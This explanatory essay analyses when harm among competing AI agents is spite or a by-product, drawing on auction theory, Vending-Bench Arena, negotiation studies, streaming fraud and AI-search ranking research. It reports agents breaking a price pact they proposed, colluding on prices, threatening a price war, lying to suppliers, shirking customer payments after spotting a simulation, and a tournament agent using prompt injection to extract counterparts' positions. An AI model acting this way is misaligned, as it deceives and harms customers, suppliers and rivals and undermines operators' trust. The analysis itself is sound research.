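In a market with three agents, one that raises its output from 30 to 40 units lowers its own profit by 100 and each rival's by 300. This is spite, and it leaves the agent earning more than its rivals. If an operator then sets the other two agents' output to match the highest earner's, the price falls to the unit cost and no agent makes a profit.

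The agents then remain stuck at that output. An agent that cut its output back to 30 would raise the price to 20 and earn 300, but the others would earn 400 each at that price. An operator who copies the highest earner would therefore drop the agent that cut back.

Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a general version of this in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997). In his model, firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most and occasionally try a different output at random. If these experiments are rare, the industry spends nearly all its time at the output where price equals the cost of making one more unit. This happens even with only a few firms, though economists usually expect it only with a great many sellers. Copying the leader is enough to produce this outcome, even if no firm wants to harm anyone.

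Buyers gain 3,150 from this sort of spite, because they get 120 units at a price of 10 instead of 90 units at 40, while the sellers lose 2,700 in total. A marketplace operator may therefore not want to stop it.

The result depends on the agents sharing a price. Suppose instead that each agent sells in its own town, where the price is 70 minus that agent's output. An agent that makes 30 units still earns 900, and one that makes 40 still earns 800. But its output doesn't affect the agents in the other towns, which still earn 900, so the overproducing agent comes last and the operator drops it.

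In a mixed pool, the operator also compares the three agents with agents in other towns, so the two local rivals' combined loss of 600 is averaged over more rivals. An agent that overproduces loses 100 itself, so it gets ahead of its average rival only if the pool has fewer than seven agents, including itself.

### Bidding up a rival's costs

Sellers also compete to buy stock, advertising space or computing time. Some of these purchases go through second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that cares only about its own profit should bid exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

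In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an agent's bid can determine what a competitor pays. Suppose an agent values an advertising slot at 60 and its only competitor bids 100. If the agent bids 60, the competitor pays 60. If the agent bids 95, the competitor pays 35 more and the agent gains nothing.

It could do this safely only if it knew the other bid. Suppose the competitor bids what the slot is worth to it, which is equally likely to be 90 or 100. If the competitor bids 90, the agent's bid of 95 wins, and the agent loses 30 because it pays 90 for something worth 60. The competitor misses out on a profit of 30. On average, bidding 95 costs the agent 15 and the competitor 32.5. Under the condition for costly harm, this is worthwhile in a selection pool of two or three agents but not in a pool of four.

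*The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) works out how people bid if they dislike their rivals' profits. In second-price auctions, they bid more than the item is worth to them, so the seller earns more than in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. Without spite, the two kinds of auction would bring in the same amount on average. The paper argues that spite explains bidding in laboratory auctions better than the leading alternatives do.

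*Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, by Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), gives each bidder a weight α on its rivals' losses and 1 − α on its own profit. If the item's value to each bidder is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a bidder who values it at v should bid

(v + 100α) / (1 + α)

in a second-price auction. The formula does not contain the number of bidders, but relative selection brings that number back in. Comparing an agent with the average of its N − 1 rivals amounts to setting α at 1/N, provided that all of them take part in the auction. An agent that values the item at 60 should then bid 73 in a pool of two, 70 in a pool of three, 64 in a pool of ten and 60.4 in a pool of a hundred. All of these are well below 95, because the agent does not know what the others will bid.

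In a first-price auction, a losing bid does not change what the winner pays, so an agent cannot use one to hurt the winner. Spiteful bidders still bid more than selfish ones, because winning keeps the item from a rival. With two bidders and the same range of values, an agent that values the item at 60 should bid 30 to maximise its own profit, and 40 to maximise its lead in profit over the other bidder.

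Brandt and colleagues also point out that in a closed market, a competitor's loss may later benefit the bidder, because a rival that overpaid today may have too little money to bid tomorrow. An inflated bid that counts as spite within one auction could therefore be by-product harm over a whole season, if selection is based on the season's profit.

### Vending machines alone and side by side

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents on nearly the same business task with and without competitors. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

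In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut each other or make deals, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. Over five solo runs, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed.

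Some news reports confuse the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, attributes the $11,182 to a year of "competitive vending machine operation".

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) makes the same comparison for three newer models, using six solo runs per model and four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
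|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All five models earned less in the Arena than they did alone. Sharing customers probably explains much of the drop, but the tests differ in other ways. Arena agents can also email each other, trade and send each other money, any of which could change how they run their businesses. The locations may differ too. The solo instructions put the machine outdoors on Bay Street in San Francisco, while the July agents learned that theirs was on a busy tourist street. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's solo average, so chance also affects the results.

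The percentages therefore do not measure reach, h, for any particular act. They combine everything the rivals did, including turning up.

The choice of test could still affect which model an operator keeps. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the solo test but finished behind it in the July Arena round, though that gap was only about $400 and could easily be chance. In September, GPT-6 Sol came first in both tests.

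### Undercutting and broken agreements

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the July round, in which all three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that none of them sell it for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option. In the logit formula, a tiny price difference therefore produces an enormous difference in score. Suppose 90 customers want a drink. If three agents all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one agent charges $2.14 and gets all the customers, it makes $57.60 and the others make nothing.

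Something similar happened to Opus 5. Its water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Sizov (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same report. Sol's undercutting was by-product harm, because Sol made its money from the customers it took.

A much lower price would not have helped Sol. An agent that sells below $1.50 loses money on every bottle, while rivals that sell nothing lose only the daily fee that every agent pays. Such a price could benefit an agent only if its rivals matched it or ran out of money first. Rivals can run out, because in the solo test an agent that misses the $2 fee for more than ten days in a row goes out of business.

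In an earlier Arena game, Claude Opus 4.8 threatened a competitor with a price war. It asked the competitor to restore its prices and warned that the competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". An agent that makes such a threat loses nothing if the competitor gives in. The threat resembles the commitment device that Macé and colleagues describe, but there is no evidence that Opus 4.8 would have carried it out.

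Sol also tried to get Opus punished. After losing its sales, Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to the simulated management. Opus then matched the price of $2.14, and Sol emailed management asking it to enforce the agreement and to fine or disqualify Opus. According to Sizov, management answered every report by saying it might or might not act, and it never acted. Disqualifying Opus would have removed one of Sol's competitors.

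Breaking a price agreement is usually by-product harm, even when the same action would otherwise be spite. Suppose the three producers in the quantity example agree to make only 20 units each. The price rises to 70 and each earns 1,200. If one of them breaks the agreement and makes 40, the price falls to 50, and the cheat earns 1,600 while the others earn 800 each. Making 40 units was spite when the others made 30, because it lowered the producer's own profit, but here it raises that profit. An investigator who sees an agent flood a market therefore cannot call it spite without working out what the agent would have earned by producing less.

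A price-fixing agreement raises sellers' profits at customers' expense while it lasts. But rivals can undercut an agent that keeps to the agreement, so selection on relative performance works against agents that do. The results in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) are consistent with this. In five Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5, which never did.

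This is only weak evidence that collusion hurt Fable 5, because Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 when it worked alone. It may simply be worse at running a vending machine.

The models' willingness to collude can change abruptly from one version to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and never took part. Competition in the Arena cannot have caused this change by itself, because the game does not copy the winners or adjust the models between rounds.

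Training seems a more likely cause. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, links a similar jump in business performance to a decision at Anthropic. He says that Anthropic, in its report on Opus 4.8, described removing a part of the model's training that was meant to teach business skills, and that Opus 4.8 then earned much less than its predecessor.

The models may also behave differently in a real market, because they often recognise that the game is a simulation. For example, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway".

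### Controlling a rival's supplies

An agent can also hurt a competitor by becoming its supplier. Fable 5 planned to sell goods wholesale to another agent and wrote that it saw a chance to make a profit and keep the other agent dependent on it. Andon Labs reports that earlier Claude models went further, using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

An agent that sells goods to a competitor may help it at first, since the competitor presumably buys because the goods are cheap. The harm comes when the supplier raises its price, attaches conditions or stops selling. Suppose an agent buys drinks at $1.50 each and sells 30 a day to a rival at $1.80, and the rival resells them at $2.15. The supplier makes $9.00 a day from these sales, and the rival makes $10.50.

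If the supplier cuts the rival off and the rival has no other source, the rival loses its $10.50. The supplier gives up its $9.00 but may win some of the rival's customers. If 20 of them switch to its machine, it makes $13.00 from them and is $4.00 better off, so the harm to the rival is a by-product. If only 10 switch, it makes $6.50 and is $2.50 worse off, so the harm is spite.

Whether that spite would help the supplier in a pool of three depends on what the other 20 customers do. If they don't buy a drink, the average rival loses $5.25, so the supplier gains relative to its rivals. If they buy from the third seller at the same price, that seller gains $13.00, which is more than the victim lost, so the supplier loses relative to its rivals.

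Fable 5 wrote that it wanted to profit from the arrangement, which suggests by-product harm. The dictated prices also suggest by-product harm if the aim was to stop the competitor from undercutting. This interpretation relies on the agents' stated reasons, because the published examples do not include the profits each agent would have made without these tactics.

Many of the lies that Andon Labs recorded harmed suppliers instead of competitors. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Suppliers don't compete with the agent, so their losses don't in themselves improve its position relative to its rivals. The agent gains only by paying less for its stock.

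### Do market results decide which agents survive?

The agents in these tests can affect each other's profits, but selection acts on this ability only if someone keeps or copies agents based on their profits.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft researchers, models a larger market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The buyers' agents came close to the best possible outcome only when search worked ideally. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

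A seller's agent can therefore take customers from a better competitor by answering sooner. This is by-product harm again, and an operator who copied the most profitable sellers would end up with fast agents. The simulation does not create new sellers from the successful ones, however, because it is designed to measure how well buyers and sellers do and how easily they can be misled.

Other simulations also lack either interaction between agents or copying of the successful ones. In the marketplace of Kim and colleagues, models can take each other's customers, but the successful models are not copied. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues copied profitable agents, but those agents could not affect each other. Copying the winners of Arena games for many rounds, and comparing them with agents copied from the winners of solo runs, could show whether interaction makes agents more harmful.

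Andon Labs replaced one agent in a real business because of poor results. Petersson says Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed a café in Stockholm for a few months and lost 6,000 in a currency he does not name. The company then put GPT-5.5 in charge. He also links the switch to Gemini's readiness to give customers whatever they asked for, including a 99 percent discount.

GPT-5.5 seemed to do better, but the comparison is unfair because Gemini ran the café during the publicity around its opening and GPT-5.5 took over when it was quieter. For the question of harm, it matters more that the two models ran the same café at different times, so neither could take the other's customers and the overlap, s, was zero. Gemini could have tried to ruin the café next door, but that would not have counted toward s, because Andon Labs was not choosing between the managers of those two cafés.

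An owner who keeps or replaces an agent based on its profit usually selects on absolute performance, which rewards profitable undercutting but not spite. The quantity example would apply if competing shops all copied the settings of whichever earned the most. This could plausibly happen once many shops use similar software, since an owner might well ask which agent the busiest shop on the street is using.

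A company that sells one pricing agent to thousands of shops would probably compare results across many towns, so the few shops that any one agent could hurt would hardly affect the average. If the company served competing shops on the same street, an agent that hurt its client's rival would often be hurting another client. The company would then have a reason to stop its agents from hurting each other's shops, but also to let them keep prices high together.

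## Negotiations between agents

In a negotiation, either side can eliminate the other's gain from a deal by refusing to agree. Refusing requires no access to the other side's machine, customers or supplies, so bargaining lets an agent affect a competitor's payoff more directly than any other setting does.

A side's disagreement point is what it gets if the talks fail. Negotiation teachers call this a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of business-school exercises for language models, defines a side's surplus as its payoff from the deal minus its disagreement point. The two surpluses add up to the pie. An agent that refuses a deal gives up its own surplus (the cost, c), and its counterpart loses the rest of the pie (the reach, h).

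An agent's refusal to deal does less harm to a counterpart that has a good alternative. If a seller would gain 80 from one buyer but could gain 70 from another, it loses only 10 when the first buyer refuses.

### Refusing a low offer

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have a surplus of 100 to divide, and both sides get nothing if the agents fail to agree. The seller's agent makes a single offer that leaves the buyer 20. If the buyer's agent refuses, the buyer loses 20 and the seller loses 80.

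If the operator compares buyers only with other buyers, this refusal never improves the buyer's standing, because the seller's loss doesn't count and the buyer falls 20 behind the other buyers. If the operator compares buyers and sellers in one pool, whether the refusal helps depends on the size of the pool.

| Selection pool | Refuser's loss | Average rival's loss | Does selection favour refusal? |
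|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers only, any number | 20 | 0 | No |
| Mixed, N = 4 | 20 | 26.7 | Yes |
| Mixed, N = 5 | 20 | 20 | Breaks even |
| Mixed, N = 11 | 20 | 8 | No |

In a mixed pool, an agent gains by refusing an offer if the number of agents in the pool is smaller than the total being split divided by the offer. For example, an agent offered 10 out of 100 gains by refusing if the pool has fewer than ten agents. An agent offered an equal split never gains by refusing, because it loses as much as its counterpart.

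Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, derived the same limit. In their model, every player offers every other player either an equal split or a very small share. Some players accept anything and others refuse small shares. Players can't tell the two types apart, but they know how many there are of each. In a population below the limit, the refusers earn more than the others and multiply until small offers are no longer profitable. Everyone then offers an equal split for fear of refusal rather than out of fairness.

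The limit can also apply to small groups inside a large population. A refuser then falls behind players in other groups, who lose nothing, but gets ahead of others in its own group. Huck and Oechssler show that if groups stay below the limit, nearly all offers are equal in the long run, however large the population.

This result holds only if players adjust their offers to the population. If players inherit their offers as fixed habits, small offers prevail in the long run. Once everyone offers an equal split, nobody has a small offer to refuse, so players who would accept any offer can spread by chance. When there are enough of these players, small offers earn more again.

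Players who refuse unfair offers may also make them. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) includes a "spiteful" strategy that does both. In its simulations, an unfair offer leaves the other side a tenth of the total. With random pairing, 71 percent of the populations ended up with everyone making and accepting unfair offers. When players were more likely to meet a different type, by about as much as in a population of eight, no population ended that way, and 73 percent became a mixture of spiteful players and players who offered equal splits but accepted anything.

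### Refusal as an investment

A buyer can also recover what it loses by refusing an offer. Suppose the buyer refuses 20 today, and the seller learns from this and offers 50 in every later negotiation. The buyer loses 20 once and gains an extra 30 from each later deal, so it is ahead after the next one. If they can meet at most once more, refusing raises the buyer's expected total when the chance of that meeting is above two thirds.

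This kind of refusal raises the buyer's own absolute payoff, so the seller's loss is by-product harm, and selection favours the refusal even in a pool of only buyers. Like the commitment devices Macé and colleagues describe, it works only if sellers find out how the buyer behaves.

An investigator can separate the two kinds by looking at refusals that cannot influence later offers, such as those in a single anonymous meeting. Even then, people refused more than half of offers below a quarter of the total in experiments that Huck and Oechssler cite. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) checked how refusers divided money when the other person had no say. Some divided it fairly, while others behaved in a way the researchers call spiteful. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) argues that even fair-minded refusers must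 have at least a slight preference for the other side to lose.

Language models also often refuse low offers unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers, according to several studies described in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). They may have learned this from human writing, so it is not evidence that selection rewarded refusal.

In longer negotiations, LLM agents rarely fail to reach agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that 98 to 99 percent of simulated supply-chain negotiations ended in a deal. However, the agents took about three rounds, while ideally rational agents would have needed one or two. Their deals captured about 95 percent of the possible gain before subtracting the cost of delay, but only about two thirds after subtracting it.

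Delay is a partial refusal. If stalling shrinks the pie of 100 by a tenth and the shares stay the same, the buyer loses 2 and the seller loses 8. These losses are in the same ratio as those from an outright refusal, so stalling is advantageous in the same pools as refusing.

Owners can deliberately make their AI agents tough negotiators. Hadfield and Koh explain that people often gain by delegating to a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a person's. They warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from trade.

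Suppose pairs of agents negotiate over how to divide 100 units. Tough agents insist on 80, while soft agents accept 20 from a tough agent and split evenly with each other. Two tough agents reach no deal and get nothing. In a large population, tough agents earn more than soft ones until they make up 60 percent of the population. At that point, 36 percent of talks fail, and the average agent earns 32 instead of the 50 it would earn if all were soft. Selection on absolute payoffs is enough to cause this, even if no agent is spiteful.

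### Outbidding and exclusive deals

A buyer compared only with other buyers gains no advantage from refusing a seller, but it can still harm those other buyers. Suppose buyers A and B each value an item at 100, and B is about to buy it for 60. If A buys it for 70 instead, A gains 30 and B loses the 40 it would have gained, which is by-product harm. If A pays 105, A loses 5 and B still loses 40, which is spite.

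A could also pay for exclusivity. Suppose the seller can make items for 40 each and was going to sell one to each buyer at 60. A pays the seller an extra 20 to turn B away, which replaces the profit from selling to B. B loses 40 if it has no other source.

| Act | A | B | Seller | Buyers compared only with buyers | One mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses an offer of 20 | −20 | 0 | −80 | Never pays | Pays if N is below 5 |
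| A outbids B at 105 | −5 | −40 | +45 | Pays if N is below 9 | Never pays |
| A buys exclusivity for 20 | −20 | −40 | 0 | Pays if N is 2 | Never pays |

Overpaying fails in a pool that mixes buyers and sellers because the seller is also a rival and gains more than B loses. An operator who separates buyers from sellers to discourage refusals may therefore encourage buyers to overpay.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which agents lost agreed deals to rivals. The same nine negotiating programs played both carriers and shippers, and every carrier negotiated with every shipper at once. A matching procedure then favoured the cheapest carriers and the best-paying shippers, so a carrier could agree a price and still lose the load to another carrier that had agreed a lower one. The researchers compared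 carriers only with carriers and shippers only with shippers.

One program had learned to negotiate with a single opponent at a time, without rivals that could take a deal it had already agreed to. As a carrier, it won a load in 62 percent of negotiations when there were equal numbers of carriers and shippers. When only seven shippers remained for the nine carriers, its success rate fell to 16 percent and its average margin fell from $90 to $41.

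The simplest program did the opposite. When shippers were scarce, it won loads 94 percent of the time, but at an average of $62 below the normal rate for the route. A carrier without a load scored zero, so the program would have done better by staying out. It also denied other carriers the loads it took, but they did not lose enough to offset its own losses. It still finished last among the carriers, and selection on either absolute or relative performance would have eliminated it.

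### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals over the company's chat system without consulting them.

The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

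For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

Each extra dollar a seller gained came from the buyer. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Competition between buyers sometimes raised prices too. An Opus agent asked $60 for a ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and settled for $35.

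The extra deals are harder to trace, because comparing Opus users with Haiku users cannot show whether those deals came at Haiku users' expense. The gap between them would be two deals if each Opus user had taken one deal from a Haiku user, or if each had made two additional deals that harmed nobody.

Nobody used these results to select agents. If a company had used them to choose between Opus and Haiku, the models would have been rivals, and each dollar Opus took from a Haiku counterpart would have raised Opus's result and lowered Haiku's. But Opus would also have won on absolute performance, so its gains are not evidence of spite.

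The employees would have been poor at selecting the better model, because users cannot select for an advantage they don't notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up by Anthropic in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

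Hard bargainers had a slight advantage in the book trades, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners wanted less so that everyone would get one. An operator who kept the agents with the best books would tend to drop these cooperative agents, even though they had helped the group.

### Tournaments and their scoring rules

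*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, an MIT competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

Each agent negotiated with all of the roughly 200 others and competed with them for prizes. Refusing an offer of 20 out of 100 would have lowered the average rival's total by only about 0.4 points, so refusal would have improved an agent's position relative to the average rival only if the offer was below about half a point. Roughly a third of the talks still failed, though the ranking gave agents almost no reason to block a deal.

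The scoring rule also discouraged ruthlessness, because scores depended on how much value an agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, how quickly they agreed, and how satisfied the counterpart was afterwards. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages, a technique called prompt injection, to make counterparts reveal their positions. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent for counterpart satisfaction and did not win overall. The agent with the best combined results prepared carefully before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked near the top for value claimed, value created and counterpart satisfaction.

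The agents rated their own rivals, so they could have given them low ratings to get ahead, as could a model that judges its competitors' answers. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that any agent did this.

In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), every model negotiates with the same kinds of simulated counterpart. These counterparts are not ranked, so a model cannot lower a rival's score by refusing a deal.

Zhu and colleagues instead had 13 models negotiate with each other and ranked them by their share of the total value. This rule can reward a model for harming its counterpart, however many models are ranked. An agent that gets 70 out of 140 has a 50 percent share. If it accepts 60 out of 100, its share rises to 60 percent, although its client gets 10 less and the counterpart gets 30 less.

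## Feeds, search results and shared pools of attention

People who scroll through a feed or ask an AI search tool for a product look at only a few items. An agent that writes posts or product descriptions can therefore take attention from competitors it has never dealt with. If a search tool recommends three products and an agent rewrites its client's product description so that the product moves from fourth place to third, the product that was third drops off the list.

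When a streaming service divides a fixed sum among artists, every extra play for one artist reduces what the others earn. An agent can also disparage a competitor in its own posts, leave false reviews on the competitor's page, or write text that leads an AI search tool to rank the competitor lower.

Attention that one competitor loses often goes to another, which leaves little room for spite. Suppose an agent spends c to win attention worth a, all of it from its N − 1 rivals. Its own payoff changes by a − c and the average rival loses a/(N − 1), so the agent gains ground if

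c < a × N/(N − 1)

If the agent spends less than the attention is worth, it makes a profit and the harm to rivals is a by-product. If it spends more, the harm is spite, which helps the agent only within a narrow range. It can spend up to twice what the attention is worth when it has one rival, but only 11 percent more than that worth when it has nine.

Suppose ten sellers have equal sales, and one posts false reviews that drive 90 customers, each worth $1, away from a competitor. If those customers spread evenly over the other nine sellers, the reviewer and the eight bystanders each gain $10, before the cost of the reviews. The average rival loses $1.11, so the reviews improve the reviewer's position relative to that average only if they cost less than $11.11. If the 90 customers stop buying altogether, the reviewer gains nothing and the average rival loses $10. Any spending on the reviews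 is then spite, but it still improves the reviewer's relative position if it is less than $10.

### A shared payment pool

Suppose a streaming service divides $1,000 among three artists in proportion to their plays. They have 1,000, 4,000 and 5,000 plays, so they get $100, $400 and $500. The first artist then buys 2,500 fake plays for $200. With 12,500 plays in total, each play earns 8 cents instead of 10. The first artist gets $280 and keeps $80 after paying for the fakes, while the others' payments fall to $320 and $400.

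| Fake plays bought at 8 cents each | First artist, after paying for them | Second artist | Third artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| 600 | $103 | $377 | $472 |
| 1,250 | $100 | $356 | $444 |
| 2,500 | $80 | $320 | $400 |

At this price, the first artist earns most by buying about 600 fake plays, and the others' losses are by-product harm. Buying more than 1,250 is spite, because the first artist loses money too. At 2,500, the first artist loses $20 and the others lose an average of $90 each, so the first artist still gains relative to the other two. If the selection pool also included seven artists on other services, the average loss among the first artist's competitors would fall to $20, and the purchase would no longer improve the first artist's relative position.

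Michael Smith, a North Carolina man, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after flooding streaming platforms with fake songs and automated listeners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he collected more than $8 million in royalties and used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

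Smith paid subscription fees for his bot accounts, but each bot still earned more in royalties than its subscription cost, as *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose 1,000 listeners pay $10 each, the service passes $7 of each fee to artists, and everyone plays 100 songs. Each play earns 7 cents. A bot account that plays 5,000 songs adds $7 to the pool and takes out about $334. Its owner profits by $324, and the other artists lose $327 between them.

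The service could instead divide each listener's $7 only among the artists that listener played. The bot's owner would then get back at most $7 of the $10 fee, and no other artist would lose anything. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no artist can profit from fake accounts or bribed listeners under any rule that divides each fee separately.

The proof concerns only the cheat's own profit, so it doesn't rule out cheating at a loss to hurt rivals. Suppose an artist pays a real listener's $10 fee on condition that the listener plays only that artist's songs. If the listener used to play only other artists, the briber gets $7 back and loses $3, while the others lose $7 between them. The bribe therefore improves the briber's relative position in a pool of two or three artists, where rivals lose more than $3 each on average.

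Dividing each fee separately also makes pay per play very uneven. Someone who plays one song a month gives its artist the whole $7, while someone who plays 1,000 songs gives 0.7 cents per play. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule that prevents this kind of fraud must allow unlimited gaps in pay per play. They propose taking a larger commission from people who listen little. This was the fairest of the three fraud-proof rules they compared using the listening histories of about 583,000 people.

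*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* puts the fraud rate for the entire catalogue at 8 percent.

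Even at the top of both ranges, fake plays of AI tracks would make up only about 2.6 percent of Deezer's streams, or roughly a third of its fraudulent streams. If Deezer paid for these plays, they would take about 2.6 percent of a common payment pool. But Deezer withholds royalties for the fraud it detects and leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. A track that nobody plays takes no money from other artists, so counting uploads greatly overstates the harm to them.

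### Rankings in AI search

An AI search tool typically retrieves several web pages or product listings, and a language model reads them together before recommending some. So one seller's text can affect where the model places every other seller. *SCI-Defense* (2026) examines a common version of this problem, in which the model usually ranks ten candidates and a seller can change only its own listing. Almost all attention goes to the top few places.

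*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a method that automatically adjusts product text to raise a chosen product's rank. The researchers tested it on four AI models with search, using Amazon products from 15 categories. With the best version, the chosen product reached the top five in 91.4 percent of cases, the top three in 86.6 percent and first place in 80.3 percent.

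If the promoted product rises from tenth place to first, each of the other nine drops one place, but they lose very different numbers of customers. Suppose the first three places bring 50, 30 and 20 customers and the rest bring none. The promoted product gains 50. The products that were first and third lose 20 each, the one that was second loses 10, and the other six lose nothing. The published success rates measure rank, not how many sales competitors would lose in practice.

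The seller gains from its own rise, so this is by-product harm. A seller in tenth place that only swapped the top two products would gain nothing, even relative to its average rival, because one rival would gain what the other lost. A seller in second place would gain from the same swap because it would move into first.

Some of the attacks in *SCI-Defense* add first-person testimonials that compare the product with others. An invented testimonial of this kind works as both a false review and disparagement of the other products, even though it appears in the seller's own listing. It also harms buyers who believe it. The platform can rank suspicious listings lower.

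These methods work less well when many sellers use them. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites work by Puerto and colleagues showing that overall gains shrank when several documents applied the same rewriting strategies. The paper's own method chooses a strategy after considering the competing documents, and it outperformed 15 single strategies and two agent-based methods. Agents that write for AI search therefore have a reason to study their rivals' pages, even if they only want to improve their own.

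Estimates of how much rewriting a page helps it are easy to misread. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) criticises the widely repeated claim that it can increase visibility by up to 40 percent. That figure comes from a simulator in which the model had already received five documents. A real page must first be retrieved, and its visibility then varies with the search tool, the date and the wording of the question.

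The same survey points out that helpful rewriting and hidden instructions both work by changing the text the model reads. A platform therefore can't block this channel completely without also preventing sellers from improving their descriptions. It has to judge whether the changes are truthful, and sellers can adapt to its rules. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models this as a repeated game in which suppliers see the platform's defences before rewriting their pages.

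### Deceiving the audience

A message can win attention by misleading the people who read it. That harms the audience, whether or not it also harms a rival.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models on an audience's choices makes them more deceptive. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

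The headline results are a 6.3 percent gain in sales with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales and election results each combine figures from different training runs. The table instead uses only the second training method, so that each pair of figures comes from the same run.

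| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of deception | Messages with it before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
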